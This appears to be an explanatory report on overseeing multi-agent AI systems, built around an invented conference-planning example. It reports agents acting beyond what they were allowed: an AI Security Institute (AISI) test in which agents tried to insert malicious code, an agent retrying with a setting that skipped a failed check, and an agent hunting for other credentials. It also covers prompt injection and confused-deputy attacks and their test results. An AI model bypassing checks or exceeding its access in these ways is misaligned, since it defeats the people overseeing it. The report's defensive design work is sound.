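They share Bainbridge's worry that users may become complacent when an agent almost always succeeds, whereas frequent failures keep them alert. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that agent-written code was correct, because the code was hard to review. This works only if the tests cover the mistake, which was also true of the hidden defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

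### A reviewer who refused

Human review can still stop serious harm. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents took unsanctioned actions against outside people and organisations during a security test in July, and a human reviewer blocked the most serious one, an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project.

That reviewer was in a very different position from someone who answers routine requests. As a maintainer of the project, the reviewer knew the software and was responsible for it. The agent was not working for the reviewer, so the reviewer had no unfinished task that depended on approval. The proposal also came from outside, which is a reason for suspicion, whereas a request from the user's own orchestrator appears to serve the user's goal. Reviewers of a public project can also examine the proposed code, not just a one-line command.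 A member of the public who suspected the code examined it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

One refusal isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, and another maintainer might have accepted the change. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

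A company could reproduce some of these conditions. For the hall deposit, it could send the contract to a colleague in the finance department who did not organise the conference and gains nothing from a quick answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of separation because people who benefit from an agent's output have a reason not to question it. If each review took five minutes, checking the 15 irreversible actions would take 75 minutes. Checking all 300 actions would take 25 hours, an hour longer than organising the conference by hand.

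## Choosing which decisions the user keeps

At five minutes each, a user has time to review 15 actions carefully but not 300, so somebody has to decide which actions get a careful review. The cost formula helps, but it requires probabilities and losses that a company rarely knows before its first conference. Whoever sets up the orchestrator can instead sort decisions by features they can judge in advance.

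### Five questions about each type of decision

Tomašev and colleagues list features of a task that should affect how someone delegates it, including reversibility, criticality (how bad a failure would be), uncertainty, and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference). These four, plus the effect on other people, give the company five questions it can answer once for each type of action.

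1. Can someone undo the action, and would anyone notice a mistake in time? Free cancellation until 1 May only helps a user who checks the booking before then.
2. How much harm would a mistake do? Nobody can take back a typing error in an invitation or a payment to a fraudster, but the payment deserves far more attention.
3. How likely is a mistake? A familiar supplier's standard terms leave less room for error than a contract in a language the user can't read.
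4. Who else would suffer? If the hall has stairs, two colleagues may miss the conference.
5. Does the right answer depend on what the user wants? No amount of searching will tell an agent whether this user cares more about price or location.

How the user should be involved depends on the answers. When a decision depends on the user's wishes, the orchestrator should ask before the work starts, because once the work is done the user can often only accept it or throw it away. The user should approve any action that nobody can undo if a mistake would do real harm to the user or anyone else. If a mistake is likely but someone can undo it, the agent can go ahead and the user can check the result before the deadline. Agents can handle the rest alone.

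Sometimes an agent can avoid an irreversible action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and staged execution where the task permits. If the hotel subagent books only rooms with free cancellation, the user no longer needs to approve each booking, though the rooms may cost more.

It helps to judge reversibility and size of harm separately. When Anthropic graded flagged Claude Code sessions, it combined them in one scale, from 0 for a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. That scale is good enough for ranking incidents, but it has no obvious place for an action that is both irreversible and fairly harmless, such as sending 40 invitations with the wrong date.

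### Cheap decisions that still belong to the user

Suppose the user wants a retiring colleague to give the closing speech. The programme subagent could write the request, and a clumsy sentence wouldn't harm the company. Many people would still want to write it themselves. The colleague will read the message as a sign of what the user thinks of them, and the user knows things about their relationship that nobody has told the agents.

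Stefano Valente's post *The Interposition Problem* (2026), on the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, adds "identity valence" to the usual criteria. This is how far an action expresses something essential about the person. In one example, a user tells an assistant to handle the week's inbox, and the assistant sends a reply that commits the user to a meeting. The user authorised the assistant in general terms but did not make that decision.

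Approving the agent's work may not be enough for the user to keep a decision of this kind. For example, a user who accepts a finished draft could have refused it, but the agent has already chosen what to say. To keep that decision, the user could write the first version and let the agent correct the spelling.

Valente also argues that some actions, such as ending an important relationship or signing a binding contract, should stay with people even if the user agrees to delegate them. This is hard to defend as a general rule, because people have long let assistants write their letters and human agents sign contracts for them. Leaving these decisions with users by default, but letting them delegate, would protect users who care about such decisions without forcing other users to make them.

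### What each way of asking can reveal

The user can approve each action, a plan, or the work at set stages, or wait for an agent to escalate something unexpected. Each arrangement gives the user different information, so each can reveal different errors.

| Arrangement | What the user sees | Errors it can reveal | Errors it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | One proposed action | A wrong amount, date or recipient | An action that nobody proposed; a poor comparison of halls earlier on |
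| Plan approval | The intended course of work | A misunderstood goal, a forgotten requirement or an unsuitable method | A wrong detail in a later action; a departure from the plan |
| Approval at set stages | The work so far | Parts that don't fit together, such as a train that arrives after the first talk | Anything missing from the summary; harm is visible only after it has happened |
| Escalation | A case that an agent or a rule has flagged | A sold-out hall or an unusual price | A mistake that the agent doesn't notice and no rule covers |

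Approving each action is an especially poor way to catch omissions. If no subagent orders vegetarian meals, the user could read all 300 requests without finding a mistake. A plan that lists the catering requirements gives the user a chance to notice that the vegetarian meals are missing.

A plan gives the user less control over details. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a model must both choose the right subgoal and fill in each action correctly. Even with a correct plan to book the hall for 12 June, the subagent can still enter 12 July on the booking form.

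*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) combines checkpoints set in advance with reviews that the orchestrator starts itself, for example when costs accumulate or behaviour looks unusual. Tomašev and colleagues say that fixed checkpoints suit predictable work, while very uncertain work needs escalation as problems arise. Planning a conference involves both kinds of work. The company knows it will have to pay for a hall, so it can set a checkpoint for that in advance, but the orchestrator would need to escalate an unexpected problem such as the caterer going bankrupt.

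Commercial products also mix these arrangements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk operations. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to the user, who can then change its details. This is often more useful than a yes-or-no choice, because a user who sees the wrong date can correct it.

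### Two readings of the rejected plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic presents the difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That may be true, but plans may also need changing more often because each one contains many choices. If users objected to 3% of choices in both cases, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 independent choices (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39) without examining any choice more closely.

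Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to tell an agent what one wants, and it disrupts little because the work hasn't started. Refusing a command interrupts a task under way. To find out whether people examine plans more closely than single requests, researchers would have to put comparable errors into both and compare the detection rates. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers covered only single requests.

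*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how people respond to flawed plans. The analysis covered 248 of the 347 people recruited online; the rest were excluded for reasons such as failing attention checks. Each participant used an agent in a simulated environment to do six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. Three of the agent's six plans were flawed. The four groups of participants differed in whether they could edit the plans and whether they could approve, correct or replace each action.

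Averaged over the tasks, about 87% of participants who couldn't edit the plans said they trusted them, whether the plans were flawed or good. The flawed plans were tidy and covered most of what the task required, so they looked plausible. A participant who found planning difficult wrote that they mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

This suggests that even if people do pay more attention to plans, they may not find the errors. Taking part also made little difference to the average share of tasks with a correct result:

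| | Agent acted alone | User supervised each action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent planned alone | 54% | 53% |
| User could edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

He and colleagues found no significant overall effect of either kind of involvement, but two tasks show why it matters when the user is involved. In the currency task, the user wanted two exchanges. The plan put both into one step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. Nobody who had to use the original plan got a correct result, even when they supervised each action, because they couldn't add the missing step. Most people who could edit the plan didn't fix it, so only 10% succeeded without supervising the actions and 13% with supervision.

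The trip task had a good plan, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Plan approval could not have prevented this error, because the agent made it after the plan was finished. Only 3–6% of trip results were correct when the agent acted alone, compared with 22–23% when users supervised its actions. Overall, 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result, and nearly half of those failures involved wrong details in an action.

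Users sometimes made good plans worse. In the three tasks that started with a top-rated plan, editing lowered the average quality from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. In the alarm task, the agent acting alone succeeded 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% of the time when users could edit it.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its failure rates are out of date. The one-action-per-step rule was specific to this system, and participants had just learned it from a tutorial. People's trust in plausible plans may be a more lasting problem, since newer models write more convincing text.

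### Planning together in Magentic-UI

The second reading gets some support from a system in which the user and the orchestrator write the plan together. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose orchestrator directs subagents that browse the web, write code and handle files. The orchestrator asks a question if the request is unclear, then shows a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes or request a new plan, and work begins only when the user accepts. If the orchestrator later decides it needs a new plan, it has to ask for approval again.

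A separate "action guard" handles irreversible actions. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, while scrolling never does. Clicking a button is a "maybe" because it could open a menu or buy a ticket, so an AI model judges whether to ask the user.

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for an hour, on tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium tickets. Participants often edited plans, usually to add personal preferences. This fits the idea that people may reject a plan because they want something different, even when they have found no mistake. Half thought approving an item for the shopping cart was unnecessary, but several wanted to approve payments, and one mentioned emails. Three found it excessive to have to approve a revised plan after requesting the change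 themselves. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no.

These counts show what some people want, but there were too few participants to tell how common each view is. A larger test used 162 research questions, with an AI model playing the user. The system answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with the simulated user, which had extra information about each task. It asked this user for help in only 10% of the tasks. But the simulated user could also see a human-written plan, gave feedback on the system's plans, and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The gain therefore shows the value of a well-informed user, and a user who clicks "accept" may not be well informed.

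### When agents leave the plan

A user who approves a good plan still depends on the agents to follow it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers and cite five who treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent had done. One said they looked at the plan and did not care what the agent did in between. Checking a plan is much easier than reading thousands of lines of code, but it reveals little about the code if the agent departed from the plan.

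The developers had good reasons to work on plans. One had learned that an agent working alone might make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Another found that agents rarely recovered when redirected halfway, so this developer stopped the agent and started again with better instructions. Dhanorkar and colleagues therefore see reliance on plans as a practical response to having more work than anyone can review, rather than as laziness. Their evidence is limited, though, because 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most delegated fairly small tasks.

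An agent can follow a plan faithfully and still not produce what the user wanted, because the plan was too vague. A developer gave the example of a route from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may write code for exactly that route, when the developer wanted software that lets a user set the length of the break. "Book a suitable hall" is also too vague, because the user and the venue subagent may interpret "suitable" differently.

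Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four models to see how closely it kept to its plans. Giving the agent a standard plan helped it solve more problems, and periodic reminders could reduce violations. But a poor plan led to worse results than no plan, so strict obedience isn't always desirable. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls the mismatch between plan and execution the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap". In one of its test setups, a general-purpose agent receives a plan, but the software doesn't force the agent to follow it. An orchestrator that only describes the plan in its messages to subagents has the same problem.

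Approving the conference plan should therefore not count as approving whatever the agents do later. If the chosen hall is sold out, the orchestrator should look for another. It should check with the user if the new hall would change the date, the budget or wheelchair access, but not if it would change only minor details such as the colour of the chairs.

### More effort for the difficult cases

The remaining approvals don't all deserve the same effort. Tomašev and colleagues propose "context-aware" friction, meaning effort that designers deliberately add to make a reviewer think. Tasks with low criticality or low uncertainty would go through smoothly. When uncertainty is higher or something unforeseen happens, the reviewer would have to justify the decision or step in manually. The conference user might approve a train ticket with one click, but have to enter the last cancellation date from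 the contract before paying for the hall, which is hard to do without opening the contract.

Taken literally, the proposal would let a large payment through without extra effort from the user whenever uncertainty was low. Tomašev and colleagues avoid this elsewhere in their paper by requiring explicit confirmation before irreversible or high-consequence actions. A simple way to combine the two ideas is to add effort when either the stakes or the uncertainty is high.

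A company can often judge the stakes from the amount of a payment or the number of people affected. Uncertainty is harder to judge because the estimate may come from the agent, and language models are often overconfident. With an orchestrator, missing information makes this worse. A venue subagent that was not told about the wheelchairs would report high confidence in a hall with stairs, and the user would get the one-click version of the request.

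An agent's doubts can still be useful. The company could check more when the agent reports low confidence, but never check less because it reports high confidence. It could also use signs that don't depend on the agent's reported confidence, such as a new supplier, an unusual price or a departure from the approved plan. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the results more if they were similar. Comparing results can expose random mistakes, but two venue subagents that receive the same incomplete message may both choose the hall with stairs.

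### Sixteen requests instead of 300

Sorting the invented conference by these criteria leaves one plan approval and 15 candidates for action approval.

| Kind of action | Number | Who decides | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reads information | 240 | The agents | Searches that would reveal private information, such as a colleague's disability |
| Someone can undo it | 45 | The agents, after the user has approved the plan | Bookings that are about to become binding |
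| Nobody can undo it | 15 | The user, one action at a time | Small, routine purchases that the company allows in advance |

The plan should settle whatever depends on the user's wishes, including the date, the budget, the balance between price and location, and the need for step-free access. It should also name the messages the user wants to write, and it can list the six subagents and their tasks. Valente argues, in a reply to a comment on the Futurium post, that users should approve the creation of every subagent separately. For the conference, that would mean six more requests, most of which would add little to what the user had already learned from a good plan.

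Spending limits could make approval unnecessary for some of the 15 irreversible actions. Some reversible actions, however, may need more attention than they seem to. Dozens of provisional bookings can gradually fix the date of the conference, even though the user could cancel any one of them. The user could review the bookings together when the first payment request arrives, before changing the date becomes expensive.

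If the user spends ten minutes on the plan and five on each of the 15 irreversible actions, the review takes 85 minutes, whereas 300 approvals at 20 seconds each take 100. The user also has 15 times as long to consider each irreversible action. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 requests, and this user gets only 16.

The approvals work better if each request refers back to the plan. The request for the hall deposit could list each agreed requirement with its evidence, such as "step-free access" with the hall's floor plan. If the orchestrator didn't tell the venue subagent about the wheelchairs, the user would see no evidence for that requirement and have a reason to refuse.

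## Setting limits on the orchestrator and its subagents

Sorting the conference's 300 actions left the user with one plan and up to 15 irreversible actions to approve. Many of those 15 require a judgment the company has already made. If it always buys train tickets from the same railway, and nobody minds an agent spending a few hundred euros there, the user learns nothing from a fourth request to buy one. The company can instead decide once that such purchases are acceptable and have software check each one against that decision.

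Software checks the 300th payment against a limit as reliably as the first, so approval fatigue doesn't weaken authority limits. The people who write the limits can also take their time and consult a colleague in finance, which is harder when an agent is waiting for an answer. But they have to decide before they know the details of each payment.

Software can't enforce every wish as a limit. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes that software can enforce a rule at the moment of action if it can observe the relevant event beforehand, the rule is precise enough to apply automatically, and there is still time to step in. "Only approved suppliers may receive orders" passes this test, but "rank suppliers fairly" fails because people disagree about what is fair, so Koch and Wellbrock leave it to human review and later audits. For the conference, software could enforce "pay no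 more than €2,000 at a time" but not "choose a hall people will like." It could also enforce "book only step-free halls" if it has reliable information about stairs.

### What a company can limit

| What the limit covers | In the conference example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and data | The venue subagent may read hall websites but not staff calendars | Misuse of information the task doesn't need |
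| Recipients | Messages go only to staff, and payments only to approved suppliers | Leaks and payments to fraudsters |
| Money | €30,000 in total and €2,000 per payment | Large financial losses |
| Time | All permissions end the day after the conference | Action on old instructions |
| Number of subagents | No more than ten at once | Runaway costs |
| Depth of delegation | Subagents may not create subagents of their own | Long chains that nobody can follow |
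| Forbidden actions | No agent may change bank details or its own limits | Harm that no conference could justify |

Limiting which tools an agent can use is often too coarse. Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to also specify the allowed operations, such as reading certain rows of a database but not changing them. Common software doesn't always support this. For example, Tomašev and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, gives a caller full use of a tool and has no built-in way to restrict the caller to reading.

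Listing every permitted action is also difficult, because agents can come up with actions nobody thought of. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) therefore find it more practical to restrict which files and other resources an agent can reach. A company can list the folders the venue subagent may open far more easily than everything the subagent might do with them.

Some limits still apply when another safeguard fails. Reid and colleagues recommend caps on the number of subagents, how often they call other systems and the resources they use, because these caps remain in force if the orchestrator stops and its subagents don't. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) also caps the number of irreversible actions. If a company expects 15 such actions and sets a cap of 20, an agent that tries to send hundreds of messages can send at most 20.

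### Four approvals instead of 15

Suppose the company sets four limits for the invented conference: €30,000 in total, €2,000 per payment, approved suppliers only, and messages to staff only. Anything outside these limits needs the user's approval.

| Irreversible actions | Number | Within the limits | Needing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 8 | Four batches of train tickets (€450 each), the caterer's deposit (€1,500), printing (€300) | The hall deposit (€3,000), the hotel bill (€6,000) |
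| Messages | 5 | Four messages to staff | A request to an outside speaker |
| Contract terms | 2 | The caterer's terms, which the company accepted when it approved the supplier | The hall's terms |
| Total | 15 | 11 | 4 |

At five minutes each, these approvals now take the user 20 minutes per conference instead of 75. If writing the limits takes two hours, the company comes out ahead at the third conference, when it has saved a total of 165 minutes of approval time.

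The €2,000 limit should not be a guess. An approval is worth its cost when p × d × L > c, so the largest loss that doesn't justify one is:

L = c / (p × d)

A five-minute review costs €5 if the user's time is worth €60 an hour. Suppose a careful user catches 90% of mistakes, and the company loses the whole payment when one gets through. The limit for payments without approval should then be about €5,600 if one payment in 1,000 is wrong, or €560 if one in 100 is. A limit of €2,000 fits an error rate of one in 360. A company without records could start with a low limit and raise it as it gains experience. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose capping transactions for agents that have not earned trust and placing fewer restrictions on those with a good record.

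These limits restrict who receives a message, not what it contains. An invitation with the wrong date would reach all 40 staff without approval, because every recipient is allowed. In the earlier calculation, a careful user's 20-second look at the invitations was worth more than the time it took, so the company may want to keep that approval as a fifth.

### Narrowing authority at each handoff

The orchestrator needs broad authority because it is responsible for the whole conference, but a subagent that only compares halls does not. Under narrowing, a subagent may have only the part of the orchestrator's authority that its task requires.

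Muruaga states this mathematically. An agent's authority S has four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it must not take (X). Software combines the orchestrator's authority, marked o, with the role the company has defined for the subagent, marked r:

S = (Rₒ ∩ Rᵣ, Aₒ ∩ Aᵣ, Dₒ ∩ Dᵣ, Xₒ ∪ Xᵣ)

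The symbol ∩ keeps only what is on both lists, and ∪ keeps everything on either. Each handoff can therefore only remove permissions or add prohibitions.

Suppose the orchestrator may search, book, make payments and email staff, and the venue role allows searching, booking and reading calendars. The venue subagent may then only search and book. It can't read calendars because the orchestrator doesn't have that permission, and it can't make payments or send email because its role doesn't include them. If it creates another subagent to compare floor plans, the software repeats the calculation starting from the venue subagent's permissions, so the new subagent can at most search and book.

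Restricting a subagent's authority to its task matters as much as containing it within the orchestrator's, because an exact copy of the orchestrator's authority would satisfy the containment rule. Muruaga proves that a subagent can never reach more than the agent above it, provided that it also inherits the record of what that agent has already used up. But the proof allows the reach to stay the same at every level. Muruaga's default settings also cut the permitted damage by 30% at each handoff, which leaves 34% after three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). A fixed cut is simple to apply, but a carefully written role is a better way to narrow authority, because a subagent that books a hall has to pay the same price as the orchestrator would.

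Muruaga tested the software on 99 invented chains with two to eight handoffs. It gave the expected answer every time, allowing 23 requests and refusing 76. Since Muruaga wrote both the software and the test chains, this shows that the software follows its design but doesn't show that the design covers what real agents will do.

For agents that belong to different companies, Tomašev and colleagues suggest putting the limits into a digital token. A token might give read-only access to one project folder. Any agent that passes the token on can add further restrictions.

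### Permissions that run out

Tomašev and colleagues propose separate permissions for doing a task and for delegating it, since an agent may be good at a task but bad at judging which other agents to trust. The travel subagent, for example, might be allowed to see passport numbers but not to pass them on. An independent verifier would have to approve before the subagent could hand that part of its work to another agent.

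Ibrahim and Li describe several other conditions on delegation. The user could let an agent act only until Friday, only from the company's network, or only if two managers agree. The user could also limit the number of further handoffs. With a limit of zero, the agent has to do the work itself. With a limit of one, it may delegate once, but the next agent may not delegate further.

Ibrahim and Li's software records each delegation as a link from a person or agent to another agent. An agent may open a file only if an unbroken chain of valid links leads back to a person who may open it, and only while the agent is working in the right area, such as the conference project. They prove that every permission an agent has under these rules traces back to such a person. If a link expires or the user withdraws it, every agent further down the chain loses the access that depended on it.

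An agent may still have access by another route. If two colleagues have delegated to the travel subagent and one withdraws, the subagent can continue under the other's authority. A company that wants to cut an agent off completely has to remove every chain that reaches it. The proof also doesn't guarantee that each step is narrower than the last, because Ibrahim and Li leave it to each field to define what counts as narrower.

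Withdrawing a permission achieves little if the software checks permissions only when a task begins. Reid and colleagues therefore want the software to interrupt work in progress when permissions change, and to check authorisation again at every privileged action. In an example from Koch and Wellbrock, a purchasing agent relies on an outdated supplier record and sends a normal-looking order to a company that is not on the approved list. The list was correct, but nothing checked the order against the list when the agent sent it.

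Approvals need the same precision. In Muruaga's system, an approval works once, for one exact action in one session. If the user approves a €3,000 payment to one hall, no agent can use that approval to pay a different hall or to pay the same hall twice.

Such checks take almost no time. Ibrahim and Li tested theirs on artificial copies of the permission structures in Google Drive and Slack. Even on the largest copy, with about 786,000 recorded relations, the median check took less than seven milliseconds. At that speed, checking all 300 conference actions would take about two seconds, while a user would need 100 minutes. These figures don't show that the checks prevent harm, since they measure only speed.

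### Orders that seem to come from the user

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's message would normally appear. Whatever the orchestrator asks for therefore looks as if the user had authorised it, a problem that doesn't arise with a single agent.

Suppose the user asks for a staff conference, and the orchestrator decides to fill empty seats by inviting customers. It tells the invitations subagent to email the customer list. Comparing this instruction with the user's request would show that the user never mentioned customers. But a check inside the subagent can only compare the subagent's actions with the orchestrator's instruction, and those match.

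Anthropic therefore uses an AI model to check each task when the orchestrator delegates it. The model can compare the task with the user's own words, which are still available at that point, and refuse the delegation. A second check reviews everything the subagent did before its result goes back to the orchestrator. The second check matters because a subagent with a harmless task may read a web page that contains hidden instructions and follow them, an attack known as prompt injection.

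The second check can only attach a warning to the result. It can't recover a payment the subagent has already made. Neither check is designed to detect that the orchestrator forgot to mention the wheelchairs, because that omission makes the task incomplete, not unauthorised. A staff-only limit on the email system would be a simpler way to stop the customer invitations, because it applies no matter who seems to have given the order.

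Subagents can also mislead one another. Reid and colleagues discuss the "confused deputy", an old computer security problem in which someone who lacks a permission gets someone who has it to act for them. For example, the programme subagent, which may not pay anyone, could ask the catering subagent to pay a speaker's fee. Reid and colleagues say language models are especially prone to this because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction. Narrowing permissions alone doesn't prevent it, since the catering subagent is allowed to pay. The payment system would also have to check whether the agent that first requested the payment was allowed to make it.

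Ibrahim and Li show how narrow permissions can contain an attack. In their example, a design document contains a hidden instruction to publish a company's code. The subagent that reads the document has permission only to read, so it can't publish anything. But it reports to an orchestrator that can give another subagent permission to publish. If the report includes the instruction and the orchestrator acts on it, the code can be published without any subagent exceeding its permissions. The company therefore still needs a limit on publishing code, or a person who approves it.

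### Two ways to overspend

If the company gives each of the six subagents an allowance of €10,000, each allowance passes the containment rule because it is below the orchestrator's €30,000. But together, the subagents can spend €60,000.

Muruaga's proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only a single chain from the user down to one subagent. Each agent inherits the spending of the agents above it, but the proof doesn't cover the agents beside it. The company could give each subagent €5,000 instead. Then the total would be safe, but the venue subagent couldn't afford a €9,000 hall, and the invitations subagent would have money it didn't need.

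A shared account works better. The software allows a payment only if:

money spent + money committed + this payment ≤ €30,000

Committed money includes bookings that will soon become binding, and payments that the software has allowed but the bank hasn't completed. If the software doesn't count this money, two subagents could spend the same balance. For example, if €3,000 is left and both try to pay €2,000 at the same moment, the software checks each payment against the full €3,000 and allows both, so the company overspends by €1,000. To prevent this, the software has to set aside the money for one payment before it considers the next.

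The limit per payment has a different gap. The hotel bill of €6,000 should go to the user, but three payments of €2,000 would each pass. This can happen without any dishonesty by the agent, because the hotel's website may offer instalments, or the agent may try a smaller payment after one fails. Agents look for ways around obstacles. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent's attempt to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with a setting that skipped the check.

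To close this gap, the software can add up all payments to the same supplier for the conference, whichever subagent makes them. The first €2,000 hotel payment would go through, and the second would need approval. The four batches of train tickets would still go through, because they total €1,800. A supplier that uses two names could get around this rule, so the company should also compare bank details.

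### Harmless actions that do harm together

Spending is one case of a wider problem, in which each action is acceptable on its own but the combination isn't. An agent that is allowed to read confidential files and send email can leak the files. These permissions may also be split between subagents. If the travel subagent reads passport numbers and the invitations subagent writes to a hotel, checking each one separately won't reveal a problem.

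Muruaga addresses this with X, the list of forbidden combinations. The software records what the agents do during a session, and once they have taken one action in a forbidden pair, it refuses the other. The list can also include longer sequences, such as reading a file, copying it and then sending the copy.

Muruaga tested this on InjecAgent, a public collection of 1,054 attacks on AI agents. With the full list, none of the 544 attempts to steal data succeeded. The method has a proof that no forbidden outcome can occur, but the proof assumes the list is complete. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. The other 510 attacks each needed only one action to do harm, and 60.4% of them still succeeded because that action was allowed on its own. A payment to an approved supplier for something nobody ordered would be a similar case.

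A second test assumed that an attacker had already taken over the model. Muruaga used 609 task-and-attack pairs from AgentDojo, a simulated environment with office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In each pair, the test inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate action.

| Type of attack | Success without the limits | Success with the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money to an attacker | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
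| Deleting or destroying something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 12 created false calendar entries during tasks where creating entries was allowed. A limit on types of action can't block false entries without also blocking correct ones.

The protection reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed. In 949 pairings, that share fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person who gave those approvals. Completion of travel tasks did not fall once approvals were available, while completion of banking tasks fell by ten points. Some approvals are therefore worth keeping because they let useful work continue. All of these results come from synthetic tests of a system by its own designer, and an attacker who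 adapted to the limits over many steps might do better.

Forbidding combinations of actions can also block things people need. If no agent could write to outsiders after reading health information, the hotel subagent couldn't ask for accessible rooms. Leaving out the two colleagues' names would avoid the conflict, as with the request for step-free access.

Muruaga's records cover only one session, so agents could read a file in one session and send it in another. Planning a conference takes weeks, and if the spending record also reset with each session, the €30,000 limit would apply to each session rather than to the whole event.

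### Who should enforce the limits

Koch and Wellbrock recommend treating the orchestrator as a "policy enforcement plane". Muruaga insists that a model must have no part in enforcing its own limits. An instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is only text, and the model may ignore it. A gateway between the agents and their tools can block the deletion whatever the model writes.

Part of this dispute is about words. Koch and Wellbrock describe a layer that manages identities, permissions, approvals and records. This layer could be ordinary software around the models rather than the AI agent that writes the subagents' instructions, in which case they and Muruaga largely agree.

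There is still a case for giving the AI orchestrator some role, because it has information about what each payment is for. It could recognise that three payments belong to one hotel bill, while a gateway has only amounts and names. But the orchestrator is also one of the agents whose mistakes the limits should contain, and strangers can influence it. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) compares it with a human colleague. An attacker who wants to manipulate a colleague has to deceive a person, and organisations train their staff to resist this. Anyone who can affect what an AI agent reads can influence how it interprets things, and the orchestrator reads reports that subagents have based on strangers' websites.

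The best arrangement is probably to let the orchestrator tighten limits but never loosen them. A gateway enforces the company's outer limits, and the orchestrator can set stricter ones within them, such as a smaller budget for the catering subagent if the hall turns out to be expensive. The narrowing formula already allows this.

In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) makes the strongest claim for outside enforcement. In Fatmi's system, a tool carries out an action only if it receives a signed permit for exactly that action, and if the permit system breaks down, the tool does nothing. Fatmi tried to get around the system on a single computer with 10,000 direct calls to a tool, 10,000 calls by another software route and 10,000 reused permits, and every attempt failed.

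However, the same paper reports that the control covered 99.93% of attempts in normal operation. By the paper's definition, the remaining 0.07% were actions that ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes them to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing can bypass the system. Fatmi also works for the company behind the system.

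The bigger difficulty is that every tool has to require the permit. An agent with a web browser and a company credit card number can pay without using the gateway. In another example from Anthropic, an agent that hit a login error began searching configuration files for other credentials. A company therefore has to prevent agents from accessing card numbers and passwords, as well as set limits.

Limits outside the agents can fail too. Muruaga's guarantees assume that an attacker can't take over the gateway or forge its digital signatures, so the company also has to protect the gateway.

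A small company can set such limits without building its own gateway. It can get a payment card with a €30,000 limit from its bank and set up an email account that sends only to staff addresses. Both limits would apply whichever agent used the card or account.

### Signing for purchases in advance

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies this idea to purchases. It standardises "mandates", digitally signed statements that authorise an agent to spend money on someone's behalf. The conference user could sign one mandate for €30,000 at the start and then leave the individual payments to the agents.

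Tomašev and colleagues value the mandate because it limits how much money the user can lose and leaves a record of who authorised the spending, which the signer can't later deny. But they note that the protocol doesn't check whether the seller or agent did the work properly, hold the money until delivery, or provide a way to get it back. If the venue subagent spends €9,000 on a hall that two colleagues can't enter because of the stairs, the payment is still within the mandate, and the company has to recover its money by ordinary means.

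Tomašev and colleagues suggest using mandates to support what they call "liability firebreaks". At an agreed point in a chain of delegation, an agent must either accept liability for everything the agents below it do, or stop and ask a person for new authority. An AI orchestrator can't pay damages, so it has to stop and ask unless its vendor or another company accepts the liability. They discuss the protocol's design but give no data on how mandates have worked for buyers.

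### The effort of writing limits, and the cases they miss

Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date. In Muruaga's tests, each area needed three to nine forbidden pairs and up to eight longer sequences. The office tasks involved 32 tools, which Muruaga first had to sort into eight types of action. The lists are short, but a security expert wrote them, and Muruaga doesn't report how many hours that took. Anthropic calls isolating an agent from the rest of a computer safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

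Companies can derive agents' permissions from those their human staff already have, as Ibrahim and Li's system does. If a user can't open the payroll folder, neither can an agent acting on that user's authority. The company then only has to decide how much further to restrict the agents.

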